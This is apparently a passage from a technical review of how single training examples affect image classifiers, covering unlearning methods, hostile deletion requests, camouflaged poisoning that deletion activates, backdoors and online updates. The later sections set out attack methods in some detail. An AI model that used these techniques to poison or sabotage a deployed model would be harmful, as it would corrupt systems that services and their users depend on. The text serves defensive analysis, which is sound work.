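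*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows how misleading one seed can be. Enlarging the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples produced a statistically significant improvement with the first seed, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers retrained with three other seeds. If retraining noise can hide the effect of 348 added examples, a single-seed result about one example calls for a lot of caution.

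### Leaving out one person's record

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, used a fixed seed to study how often one person's data changes the decision about somebody else. They consider such decisions potentially unfair because they are arbitrary. A loan applicant's result shouldn't depend on whether an unrelated stranger once applied to the same bank. For a person x, they define leave-one-out unfairness as

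$$\text{LUF}(x) = \max_{i,\,k} \Big|\Pr[h_S(x) = k] - \Pr[h_{S \setminus i}(x) = k]\Big|$$

Here h_S is a model trained on the full training set S, h_{S∖i} is one trained without example i, and k is a class. The formula takes the worst case over all deletions. With a fixed seed each probability is 0 or 1, so the result is 1 if any deletion changes the prediction and 0 otherwise.

They trained networks on German credit records, US census records (the Adult dataset), brain recordings of seizures, images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of faces. For each dataset they trained a baseline network, then retrained it 100 times, each time without one randomly chosen example. For the faces they could manage only 50 retrainings.

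Every deletion changed the prediction for at least one other input. In the Adult data, where the network predicts whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year, one deletion changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset. The deleted record belonged to a 39-year-old man in the service industry who had left school after 11th grade. One changed prediction was for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree. The original network predicted the higher income group for her with 0.87 confidence, and the retrained network predicted the lower group.

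The share of inputs whose prediction changed after at least one of 50 or 100 deletions ranged from about 4% to about 77%, with 7% for German credit, 10% for Adult and 77% for the faces. These are worst-case figures, so they are much higher than the effect of a typical deletion. The face result also includes some ordinary training noise, because the program kept generating random pairs of faces during training. A smaller experiment with fixed pairs gave similar instability but lower accuracy.

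The Adult figures also suggest that the changes fell repeatedly on the same people. If each deletion had flipped a random 2% of predictions, 100 deletions would have affected about 87% of the dataset at least once. Even at 0.2% per deletion, the share would have been 18%, but it was only about 10%. So most people's predictions seem to have been stable, except for a minority that almost any disturbance could flip.

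On most of the datasets, many of the unstable predictions had a confidence above 0.9, so they weren't limited to borderline cases. Linear models had far fewer unstable predictions, except on the faces, where they performed poorly. On every dataset but Fashion-MNIST, their unstable predictions all lay close to 50% confidence, as one would expect. Neither high accuracy nor a larger training set reliably prevented instability in the networks. Using a deeper network on Adult raised the share of unstable predictions by nearly ten percentage points. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small hostile changes to its inputs, roughly doubled the share in most cases.

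Black and Fredrikson also kept the data the same and tried 100 different seeds. The effects of changing seeds and deleting examples were similar in size overall, though seeds had a larger effect on Fashion-MNIST and German credit and a smaller one on Adult and the seizure data. We would expect this if deleting an average example mostly acted as another random disturbance. The fairness concern still applies, since a decision that depends on a seed is also arbitrary. But the experiment doesn't show that the 39-year-old man's record contained anything relevant to the woman's prediction.

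### Comparing distributions of models

Several researchers have responded by redefining influence. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible networks. The training set determines this distribution, and an example's influence is the difference between the distributions with and without it.

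Measures of that difference include the change in the average output, called mean influence, the change in the output's variance from run to run, and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outputs of one set of networks would have to move to match those of the other. In a small regression problem, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein distance changed the average only modestly but made the predictions much less certain. A different example had the largest mean influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used their method to find MNIST digits predicted to have a large effect on the variance but a small one on the mean, and retraining confirmed these effects.

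Variance across training runs matters to an owner who trains only once. Suppose the "dog" score on a test picture of a dog beats the runner-up class by an average of 1, and this lead follows a bell curve across runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. Practically every network will then classify the picture correctly. If deleting a training example raises the standard deviation to 1 and leaves the average unchanged, about 16% of networks will get the picture wrong, but a study that compared only average scores would find no effect.

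*f-INE* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The easier it is to tell the two distributions apart, the larger the example's influence. The method compares distributions of gradient products, not the models' outputs directly. These products measure how much a training step on some examples would help or harm the prediction on a test input. According to the paper, the influence formula and two other common scores gave inconsistent results when only the order of the data changed, while the *f-INE* scores were much more consistent.

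Differential privacy, a guarantee that some training procedures offer, limits the same difference in advance. Under this guarantee, removing any one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Black and Fredrikson prove that leave-one-out unfairness is then at most e^ε − 1 + δ. For ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, deleting one record can change the probability of a predicted class by at most about 0.105. Unlike the limits for convex losses, this one also holds for deep networks. For ε = 1, however, the limit exceeds 1 and is useless.

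### Memorised examples

Some examples have effects that stand out clearly from the noise. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for them by asking how much an example helps the network classify that same example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h_S(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[h_{S \setminus i}(x_i) = y_i]$$

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. The memorisation value is close to 0 for a picture of a tabby that nearly all networks recognise without having trained on it, and close to 1 for a picture that networks give its label only after training on it. The influence of a training example on a test example has the same formula, with the test example's input and label in place of x_i and y_i.

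Feldman and Zhang trained each network on a random 70% of the data, because deleting each of 50,000 examples in turn and retraining often enough would take millions of runs. For any example, they could then compare the networks trained with it to those trained without it, using the same set of networks every time. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 are trained with a given example and 1,200 without it, which gives a standard error of at most 0.017. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet.

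About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Those with values near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Feldman and Zhang then searched for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the probability of correctly classifying a test image of the same class by at least 0.15.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
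|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

The two images in a pair usually looked very similar. When the influence was above 0.4, they were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. As a check, Feldman and Zhang removed from CIFAR-100 all the training images that appeared in these pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, almost all of it because of those images.

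Their explanation is that image collections contain many rare subtypes, some with only one training example. If one of the photo service's thousand cats is hairless, deleting that picture may leave the network unable to recognise other hairless cats, whereas deleting one of hundreds of tabbies changes little. A training example is therefore likely to have a large effect on the network's prediction for an input if it resembles that input and few other training examples do.

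Averaging over examples or test images hides such effects. Only 1,015 of the 500 million possible pairs of training and test images in CIFAR-100 met the criteria. If deleting one training image lowered the share of networks that recognise a certain test image from 90% to 40% and changed nothing else, average accuracy on 10,000 test images would fall by 0.005 percentage points, while the accuracy of Feldman and Zhang's networks varied by about 0.28 points from run to run.

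The method can give an estimate well above zero for a picture whose deletion would have no effect. If a picture has one duplicate in the training data, deleting it may change nothing, because the duplicate remains. But each run trains on a random 70% of the data, which leaves out the duplicate about 30% of the time, and in those runs the picture matters. A version that retrained only the network's last layer was 720 times as fast but failed, finding only 38 CIFAR-100 examples with a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method.

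### How many examples a prediction depends on

Most test images don't depend on a single training image, but they may depend on a small group. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, measured the size of these groups. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, which would take about a week at the speed they report for a machine with eight graphics processors. For each test image they then fitted a simple formula, the datamodel, which predicts the margin of the correct class from the training examples present:

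$$\text{margin} \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

S′ is the set of examples used for training. The datamodel, not the network, gives each training example a weight θ_i, which is positive if the example's presence helps the correct class and negative if it harms it. Although training a network is far from a simple sum, the correlation between the predicted margins and the actual averages was above 0.99 on new random halves of the data. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images was 0.96.

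Ilyas and colleagues estimated how few training images they would have to delete to flip the prediction for each of 300 random test images. They removed the training images with the largest positive weights in groups of 10, 20, 40 and so on, retrained, estimated the group size at which the average margin would reach zero, and added 20% to be safe. For about half of the test images, deleting 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough, though the paper's introduction gives a figure below 200. For a fifth of the test images, deleting fewer than 40 was enough. In over 90% of cases, networks retrained without the chosen images misclassified the test image on average.

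These numbers are upper limits, since a better search might find smaller groups. They also apply only if someone knows which images to delete. The best of the less compute-intensive methods that Ilyas and colleagues tried needed more than 600 deletions to flip the predictions for a fifth of the test images. An attacker who can't train hundreds of thousands of networks might therefore have to request many more deletions than the smallest groups contain.

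CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, which may help explain why Feldman and Zhang found so many test images that depend heavily on one training image. The photo service, with a thousand pictures per class, is closer to CIFAR-100. The two studies also set different thresholds. A fall of 0.15 in the probability of a correct prediction is a large effect for one picture, but it usually isn't enough to make most networks wrong.

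### Deletion, relabelling and online updates compared

Ilyas and colleagues repeated their experiment with wrong labels in place of deletions. Relabelling 35 chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction for half of the test images, compared with 200 to 250 deletions. They point out that deletion works only if the prediction depended on the deleted images, whereas a group of consistently wrong labels can push the network towards a new answer even when plenty of correct examples remain.

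This comparison covers two of the three manipulations, leaving out online updates, and it uses groups of examples. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) compare four unlearning methods, including full retraining and the influence formula, on the same datasets. They delete 5% to 30% of the training data at a time and don't test wrong labels or online updates. Full retraining lost very little accuracy even with 30% of the data removed.

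None of these experiments applies all three manipulations, one example each, to the same network. Comparing the manipulations therefore means combining studies that used different networks, data and measures, and that had different amounts of retraining noise. Retraining from scratch makes every random choice anew unless the operator fixes the seed, and even then a small disturbance can grow throughout training. When Summers and Dinneen kept their runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the runs differed from the start. The variation shrank gradually as they moved the point of divergence later. An online step comes after training has ended, so its effect can't grow in this way unless the service goes on training. The same is true of unlearning methods that adjust the finished parameters directly. These methods may flip far fewer predictions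 than full retraining does, even if full retraining removes the example's influence more completely.

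## Removing one example by unlearning, and hostile deletion requests

The user who uploaded the tabby picture now asks the photo service to delete it. Retraining on the other 9,999 pictures would remove its influence on the classifier, but this takes a full training run and changes many unrelated predictions. Researchers have proposed faster methods, which differ in the data they need, how closely they match retraining, and how much damage a hostile user can do with a deletion request.

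### Five ways to remove a picture

In this table, θ stands for the finished parameters, g for the gradient of the loss on the deleted example, and n for the number of training examples.

| Method | Update | What the service needs for each request | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Train again on the other n − 1 examples | All remaining examples | Exact |
| SISA | Retrain one of several small networks | The rest of one shard, saved parameters | Exact |
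| Single-Step Sample Erasure | θ + (ε/(n − 1)) F⁻¹g | The deleted example, a stored matrix F⁻¹ | None for networks |
| Gradient ascent | θ + βg | The deleted example | Approximate, for linear and two-layer models under strict conditions |
| PRUNE | Add a small patch network | The deleted example | A wrong prediction on that example and no change on the others |

Full retraining is exact because the new network never trains on the deleted picture, but the network will probably still classify the tabby as a cat. In *PRUNE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted 100 random training examples and retrained. Accuracy on the deleted examples fell by 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10, by one point on MNIST, and not at all on a dataset of shopping records or one of human activity recordings. The remaining examples were enough for the networks to classify most of the deleted ones.

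SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021, reduces retraining. As Li and colleagues describe it, the operator divides the data into shards, trains a separate network on each and combines their predictions by vote. The photo service could use ten shards of 1,000 pictures. It would add each shard's pictures to training in slices and save the network's parameters after each slice. If a shard has five slices and the tabby is in the fourth, the service goes back to the parameters saved after the third, continues training from there without the tabby, and leaves the other nine networks unchanged.

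This also limits how much one deletion can change the predictions, because only one of the ten votes can change. If that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, the gap between them narrows by two. A class that leads by three or more votes therefore keeps its lead, however noisy the retraining is.

But each network learns from less data, which can reduce accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, before any deletions, SISA's accuracy was 96.1% on MNIST and 90.3% on the shopping records, compared with 98.0% and 95.1% for a single network. On the activity recordings, SISA initially matched the single network, but deleting 500 of the 8,238 training examples lowered its test accuracy by 7.3 points, while full retraining lost almost nothing. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the deleted examples making up too much of one network's shard.

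Single-Step Sample Erasure adjusts the finished parameters instead. Peste, Alistarh and Lampert (2021), in *SSSE*, start from the influence formula but replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to invert, the empirical Fisher matrix:

$$F = \lambda I + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, g_i^{\top}$$

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on training example i, and λI is a damping term. The service can build the inverse in one pass through the data. It starts with I/λ and, for each example, makes the correction

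$$F_i^{-1} = F_{i-1}^{-1} - \frac{F_{i-1}^{-1} g_i\, g_i^{\top} F_{i-1}^{-1}}{n + g_i^{\top} F_{i-1}^{-1} g_i}$$

Once the method has stored its matrix, it needs only the deleted picture to handle a deletion request. The matrix is as large as the Hessian, so larger networks need a simplified version that keeps only the blocks along the diagonal.

The factor ε in the update corrects for a difference in scale between F and the Hessian. In logistic regression, an example with x = 1 and a probability of 0.95 for the correct class contributes 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 to the curvature but only 0.05² = 0.0025 to F. If all examples were like this, a step without the correction would be 19 times too long. The difference in scale grows as the model fits its training data more closely, which probably explains Peste and colleagues' values for ε. The best ε was close to 1 for a linear model on photographs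 of celebrities, whereas they searched between 0.01 and 0.034 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. They chose ε by comparing the result with a retrained model, so a service using this method would have to retrain at least once.

The celebrity experiment removed every training photograph of somebody wearing glasses. Average accuracy on the removed photographs, over 40 attributes, was 90.1% before the removal, 87.9% after the one-step update and 87.2% after retraining. The main tests all removed groups of examples. Only a small illustration with two input dimensions removed a single example, and there the decision boundary moved towards the retrained model's boundary. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, so the method has no guarantee for a neural network.

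### When one step of gradient ascent works

Gradient ascent reverses an ordinary training step by moving the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on the deleted example. It needs no stored matrix and no other data. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Unlearn and Burn* as one of the most popular unlearning algorithms. The difficulty is choosing the step size β.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, identify a case in which a single step of the right size is close to correct. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Their networks have one layer of trainable ReLU units and distinguish two classes, with labels of +1 and −1. If such a network trains in very small steps until it fits its data, and then keeps training, its parameters approach a direction in which,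 after rescaling, they satisfy

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla f(x_i; \theta)$$

where f is the network's score and each λ_i is zero or positive. The parameters are then a weighted sum with one term per training example. The gradient of the loss on example r is a negative multiple of y_r∇f(x_r; θ), so an ascent step subtracts some amount of that example's own term. With the right β it subtracts the whole term and leaves the sum over the other examples.

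The remaining sum must also classify the other examples with a sufficient margin. In a linear model, removing example r changes the score of another training example t by λ_r times the inner product of x_r and x_t, so the proof requires the inputs to be nearly perpendicular. In a network, even a small change in the parameters can also switch ReLU units on or off. Melamed and colleagues deal with this by comparing the result with a slightly corrected set of parameters that keeps the original pattern of active units.

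They prove that the parameters after the step have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − 82ε/n to an approximate solution of the same training problem without the deleted example. With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, this bound is above 0.999. For a linear model, which has only one exact solution, they also show that the parameters after the step are close to those of the retrained model.

The photo service can't rely on this guarantee. The theorem requires the inner product of any two inputs to be at most ε/(4nw), where n is the number of training examples, w is the number of hidden units and ε is at most 0.01. For 10,000 pictures and 100 units, the limit is 0.0000000025. All 10,000 pictures would have to be linearly independent, but a space of 3,072 dimensions allows at most 3,072 linearly independent vectors. Real cat pictures also resemble one another, and the service's network has 17 layers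 and ten classes.

The theorem is still useful for understanding what happens when the step is too long. If β is c times the correct size, the parameters contain the other examples' terms plus

$$-(c-1)\,\lambda_r\, y_r\, \nabla f(x_r; \theta)$$

A mislabelled copy of the deleted example would contribute a term of the same form, so overshooting is like training on the tabby with the wrong label. It also changes the scores of other pictures that resemble the tabby. Suppose that in a linear model λ_r is 1, another cat picture has an inner product of 0.3 with the tabby, and its score for cat is 1.2. The correct step lowers this score to 0.9. A step five times as long lowers it to −0.3, which flips the prediction for that picture.

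Melamed and colleagues varied the step size for a network trained on ten examples with 1,000 dimensions. Step sizes far from the correct one left the parameters further from satisfying the conditions for a solution on the remaining data. That distance doesn't measure how many predictions changed.

Repeating the ascent step is risky because the gradient on the example grows with each step, whereas in ordinary training it shrinks as the network learns the example. In the earlier logistic model, the gradient grows from 0.05 towards 1, so each step is longer than the last. Even one step at that model's learning rate would go ten times too far, because its online steps are ten times the size of the change from a refit.

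Amnesiac machine learning, a related method, also removes too much. The operator records how each training batch changes the parameters, then later subtracts the changes from every batch that contained the deleted example. With batches of 100, this also removes the contributions of 99 other examples for each such batch. In Li and colleagues' tests, removing 100 examples this way lowered test accuracy by between 3.5 and 14.3 points, even after some further training to repair the damage.

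### A patch that forces one error

Li and colleagues take a different approach with PRUNE, which leaves the old parameters alone and adds a patch to the network's last layers. In those layers all units must be ReLUs, so the class scores are linear functions of the layers' inputs as long as the same units stay active. For the deleted example, PRUNE first finds the region of inputs that share its pattern of active units. It then picks a wrong class at random and solves a linear program for the smallest linear change m(x) to the scores that makes this class win throughout the region. A third component, s(x), equals 1 inside the region and drops to 0 outside it. The patch combines them:

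$$\text{ReLU}\big(m(x) + H s(x) - H\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(-m(x) + H s(x) - H\big)$$

Inside the region, s is 1, so the H terms cancel and the patch adds m(x). Outside it, s is 0, so both ReLUs output zero as long as H is larger than the size of m(x). Li and colleagues prove that the prediction on the deleted example changes while the predictions on the other training examples stay the same. This guarantee can't hold for an exact duplicate of the deleted example, which lies in the same region. They report complete success for single examples. When they removed 100 examples, accuracy on those examples fell by 92 to 97 points, while test accuracy fell by about one point on CIFAR-10 and not at all on the other three datasets.

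Whether this counts as unlearning is debatable. A network that had never trained on the tabby would probably call it a cat, but the patched one is made to misclassify it. Everything else the original network learned from the tabby remains, including any effect on its predictions for other cats. Li and colleagues defend the forced error because a user or auditor can check it with a single query, whereas retraining often leaves no visible change. Being easy to check doesn't bring the model any closer to one trained without the picture.

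### Deleting real examples that a prediction depends on

An attacker may ask the service to delete genuine training examples because the model needs them. Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021), in *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, studied an attacker who changes the prediction on one target input purely by leaving examples out of the training data. They tried three ways of choosing them:

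- The nearest-neighbour method removes the examples closest to the target input, skipping those that already belong to the class the attacker wants.
- The greedy method trains a model without each example in turn, removes the one whose absence most reduces the probability of the target's original class, and starts again. To choose 100 of the service's 10,000 pictures, the attacker would have to train about a million models.
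- The genetic method starts with two random sets of examples, repeatedly mixes and alters them, and keeps the sets that work best.

Barash and colleagues allowed themselves up to √n deletions, which would be 100 for the photo service. They attacked nine types of classifier, including neural networks and decision trees, on handwritten digits, film reviews, CIFAR-10 and synthetic data. When the attacker knew the victim's learning method, the attack typically succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases, with little change in overall accuracy. It succeeded less often when the attacker had to guess the method.

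They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. The attacker draws a sphere around the target input and removes every example inside it that doesn't belong to the class he wants. If enough examples remain in the sphere relative to the learner's usual error rate, a learner that performs well on the remaining data must assign at least part of the sphere to that class. That part may not include the target, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an error on the target itself.

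These attacks use many deletions. Feldman and Zhang's memorised examples suggest that deleting one example, such as the service's only picture of a hairless cat, can occasionally be enough to flip a prediction. Many of the effects they counted, though, would be too small to do this.

Barash and colleagues' attacker can remove any example, whereas a user of the photo service can only request deletion of their own pictures. If the service unlearns exactly, an attacker who withdraws pictures he uploaded earlier only produces a model that could have existed if he had never uploaded them. The withdrawal can still do harm if the service stopped collecting similar pictures because it already had his.

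An approximate algorithm gives the attacker more opportunity to do damage. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten real CIFAR-10 training images and removed each set by gradient ascent. Error on the remaining training images was usually about 3.8%, but 30.9% for the worst set. With full retraining, by contrast, the choice of images mattered slightly more as the sets got larger.

Checking that the pictures were in the training set doesn't help, because they were. SISA limits a single deletion to one vote, but an attacker with ten pictures in ten different shards can influence all ten votes. Running the test set before release would reveal an error rate of 30.9%, but probably not that the classifier now mislabels one chosen photograph or a handful of hairless cats.

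### Deleting an example that was never there

A service that uses full retraining or SISA can ignore a request to delete a picture it never trained on. Methods that compute an update from the submitted picture are vulnerable because they will compute one from any picture. Huang and colleagues' main attack exploits this by slightly altering the pixels of real training images. The attacker simulates the service's unlearning step, calculates how each pixel affects the resulting loss on the other training images, and adjusts the pixels to raise that loss.

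A short calculation suggests why small alterations matter so much. If R is the average loss on the other examples and H its Hessian, an ascent step changes R by about

$$\beta\, \nabla R \cdot g + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

At the end of training ∇R is close to zero, so the first term is small. For a picture that the network classifies confidently, g is small too, and the step does little harm. An altered picture that the network gets wrong can have a much larger gradient, and the second term grows with the square of the gradient's size. The second term is also larger when the gradient points in a direction of high curvature, where the other examples' losses rise quickly. Single-Step Sample Erasure divides by an estimate of the curvature, which might weaken the attack, but Huang and colleagues tested the attack only on gradient ascent and two variants of it.

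They attacked an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on ImageNet. An attacker with full access to the model can compute the necessary gradients exactly, while one who can only query the loss has to estimate them by trying small random changes. The table gives the fall in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with unlearning the same number of unaltered images. Each figure is an average over five sets of images, using the attack settings that worked best.

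| Altered images | CIFAR-10, full access | CIFAR-10, queries only | ImageNet, full access | ImageNet, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 62.4 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 24.7 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
| 50 | 80.8 | 14.2 | 86.2 | 50.4 |
| 100 | 81.5 | 10.1 | 88.3 | 23.7 |

In the worst cases with full access, test accuracy fell to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. The paper gives inconsistent results for the attack that uses only queries. Its abstract reports a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 8.5%, but the largest fall in its detailed results is 38 percentage points, which would leave about 50%.

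The attacker may not need access to the service's model. Huang and colleagues designed ten altered images on their own CIFAR-10 network, and these lowered the target network's accuracy on the remaining training images by 48 percentage points on average. With 100 images, the drop was under four points. They could also direct the attack at one class, while accuracy on the other classes fell by less than ten points.

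The smallest request in these experiments contains ten images, so they don't show what a single altered image can do. Some results suggest it could do a lot. The query-based attack became stronger as the request got smaller, and if the algorithm averages the loss over the requested images, a lone image determines the whole step. But Huang and colleagues analyse a simple linear classifier in which the number of altered examples needed to misclassify everything else grows with the square root of n, the number of training examples. The attacker there has to shift the parameters by a total distance of about √n. For 400 training examples of length one, that distance is 20, which takes about 40 requests if each can contribute 0.5. Misclassifying only one other example takes a shift of about one.

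An attacker who wants only one error can request deletion of the target input itself. Suppose he wants the service to misclassify the dog photograph, and falsely claims that it was part of the training data. Gradient ascent will then raise the loss on that photograph, and a large enough step will change its predicted class. PRUNE's construction works for any input, so a single false request is enough to make the network misclassify the photograph while leaving its other predictions almost unchanged. The attacker can't choose the wrong class, because PRUNE picks it at random. Li and colleagues assume that every request names a real training example, but their guarantee also holds for false requests, so it ensures that this attack succeeds.

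A service that still has its training pictures can check the assumption by requiring an exact match, which would stop all these attacks. But it would also reject honest users whose copy of a picture differs slightly from the stored one, for example because they saved it again as a JPEG file. Huang and colleagues tested more tolerant checks that compare pixels, short image hashes or the outputs of a network that measures visual similarity. Most of these worked fairly well against unrestricted alterations. But when the attacker kept the alterations small, the altered images were often closer to the originals than the honest JPEG copies were, so no threshold could accept the copies and reject the attack. The similarity network was one of the best checks against unrestricted alterations but the worst against small ones.

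A better version of the check uses the submitted picture only to find the closest match in the training set. The service then unlearns the stored picture, so altered pixels never reach the unlearning algorithm. This requires the service to keep its training data, and it doesn't stop an attacker who requests deletion of real examples whose removal damages the classifier.

The service can also limit the update. Huang and colleagues tested two forms of gradient ascent designed to protect the other predictions. One also trains on some of the remaining data, and the other penalises changes in the model's outputs on the remaining data. In the worst cases, the attack still lowered accuracy on the remaining training images by about 90 percentage points or more. This may be partly because a request to delete fewer than 128 images leads to a single step. The outputs haven't changed at the start of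 that step, so the penalty has zero gradient and can't affect the step's direction. A fixed limit on the step's length would avoid this problem, but it has to be loose enough to remove a genuine example with a large influence, and even a very small step can change the predicted class of a picture close to a decision boundary.

A service could instead retrain from scratch whenever the approximate update looks too large. In *Hard to Forget* (2021), Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld attack this kind of safeguard by adding carefully chosen noise to training examples, so that deletion requests trigger full retraining far more often. The model stays correct, but the service has to do the extra computation.

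Testing before release works better against this attack than against the others, because a fall from 88% to 3.6% would be obvious on the service's 1,000 test pictures. Checking each class separately would also catch an attack on one class. Neither check would catch the single dog photograph unless it was in the test set.

### Deleting the examples that masked an attack

A deletion request can also activate an attack that the deleted examples were masking. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) built such an attack from two sets of crafted examples. The poison set pushes the network towards a wrong prediction on one target input, and the camouflage set counteracts this effect. The attacker then asks the service to delete the camouflage set, which lets the poison set take effect.

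With a linear loss and two classes the camouflage is trivial. For every poison picture, the attacker adds the same picture with the opposite label, and the two contributions to the loss cancel exactly. A service can find such pairs by looking for pictures that appear with both labels. For networks, Di and colleagues use a method that keeps all the labels correct. They alter each camouflage picture slightly so that training on it has nearly the same effect as training on the target with its true label. To do this they minimise

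$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where a is the gradient of the loss on the target with its true label and b is the sum of the gradients on the camouflage pictures. This is zero when the two point in the same direction. They calculate both gradients on a network that they have trained on the clean and poison examples. The poison pictures come from a similar procedure that uses the wrong label for the target. No pixel value changes by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a person checking the pictures would see nothing odd.

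The attack needs hundreds of examples. On CIFAR-10, the main experiments with networks used about 300 poison images and 300 camouflage images, each set making up 0.6% of the training data. When the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time for four of the networks and about 30% of the time for two others. In a simpler test with a linear classifier separating animals from machines, 100 poison images and 200 camouflage images succeeded together about 70% of the time, and accuracy stayed at about 81.6%. On two small subsets of ImageNet, each set had to be over 6% of the training data. With an 18-layer network on one of these subsets, the poison worked in 40% of trials and the camouflage worked in half of those, for an overall success rate of 20%.

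Each rate is rough because it comes from three to ten trials. Di and colleagues argue that even a 20% success rate is dangerous, because an attacker can rehearse on his own computer and use a version that works. Ten independent attempts would give him an 89% chance of at least one success. But each trial also used a different target image, so an attacker who needs one particular photograph misclassified may find that every attempt fails. The service's own training run may also turn out differently from the rehearsal. Retraining noise is unlikely to explain the successes, since the target had to receive one specific wrong label.

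Exact unlearning does not prevent this attack. Di and colleagues used full retraining in almost all their experiments, and the attack also worked against amnesiac machine learning. They expect it to work against any method that closely approximates retraining. An approximate method that leaves some of the camouflage's influence in the network might block the attack, but only by not completing the deletion.

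Later versions plant a backdoor, which makes the network misclassify any input that contains a chosen pattern. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker can prepare the poison and camouflage examples without access to the service's model. The service checks the model for poisoning before deployment, while the camouflage is still suppressing the backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a variant in which every label is correct. The attacker takes the poison pictures from the class the backdoor is meant to produce and the camouflage pictures from other classes, and may request deletion of only part of the camouflage. Both schemes use sets of examples, and neither paper shows that deleting a single example can activate a backdoor.

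A membership check doesn't stop any of these attacks, and screening the data before training is difficult. Di and colleagues found that their poison and camouflage images had similar distributions in the network's internal features, and they expect defences that look for unusual features to miss them. They acknowledge that other researchers have since found defences against the method they used to make the poison. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes an attack on unlearning that uses correct and unusually informative examples. None of the detectors that inspect training data for poison flagged these examples on CIFAR-10.

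Testing only before the first release won't catch a hidden backdoor, so the service should repeat its tests after every deletion. Those tests may still miss it, because accuracy may hardly change and the service doesn't know which target input or pattern to try. The service could respond to a partial deletion request by removing everything else from the same contributor, which would remove the poison along with the camouflage. An attacker can get around this by uploading the poison and the camouflage from different accounts.

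## Learning from one new example by online updates

A user can change a trained model by uploading a new photo as well as by requesting a deletion. If the photo service trains on new uploads as they arrive, each one changes the parameters a little. The size of the change depends on the picture, its label and settings the service chooses.

### What sets the size of an update

Suppose a user uploads another photograph of a tabby and an annotator labels it truck by mistake. The network gives the picture a probability of 0.97 for cat and 0.001 for truck. The online update is an ordinary gradient step with the label truck, applied only to the parameters that the service has left trainable. If the service collects B examples before each update, the step uses the average of their gradients:

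$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell(\theta_{\text{old}}; x_i, y_i)$$

The effect on other pictures is easiest to calculate if the service trains only the last layer. That layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of features, the numbers that the earlier layers extract from a picture. Write h(x) for the features of the new picture x. A step on that picture alone changes the score of class k on any picture x′ by

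$$-\eta\,(p_k - y_k)\; h(x) \cdot h(x')$$

where p_k is the probability of class k on the new picture, and y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Let the learning rate be 0.01 and h(x) · h(x) be 10. One step then lowers the tabby's cat score by 0.097 and raises its truck score by 0.1. The gap between the two scores starts at about 6.9, so the service would have to repeat the step about 40 times before the network called the tabby a truck. Another cat whose features have a product of 5 with the tabby's would move half as far at each step.

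In a batch of 100, with the learning rate unchanged, the same picture moves the parameters only a hundredth as far, and changing the classifier's prediction for it would take about 4,000 steps even if the other 99 pictures had no effect. In practice it would take more, because any correctly labelled cats among them would produce larger gradients against the change as their cat scores fell. But if the service raises the learning rate a hundredfold to learn as much from each picture as before, the mislabelled tabby again moves the parameters as far as it did on its own.

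Repeated steps with a wrong label stay large until the network begins to accept that label. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, carries part of each step into the next. With the usual factor of 0.9, one gradient eventually moves the parameters ten times as far as it would in a single plain step. Training more layers also lets the features change, which usually increases the effect. Freezing most of the network is still not safe, because errors in the last layer alone can change every prediction.

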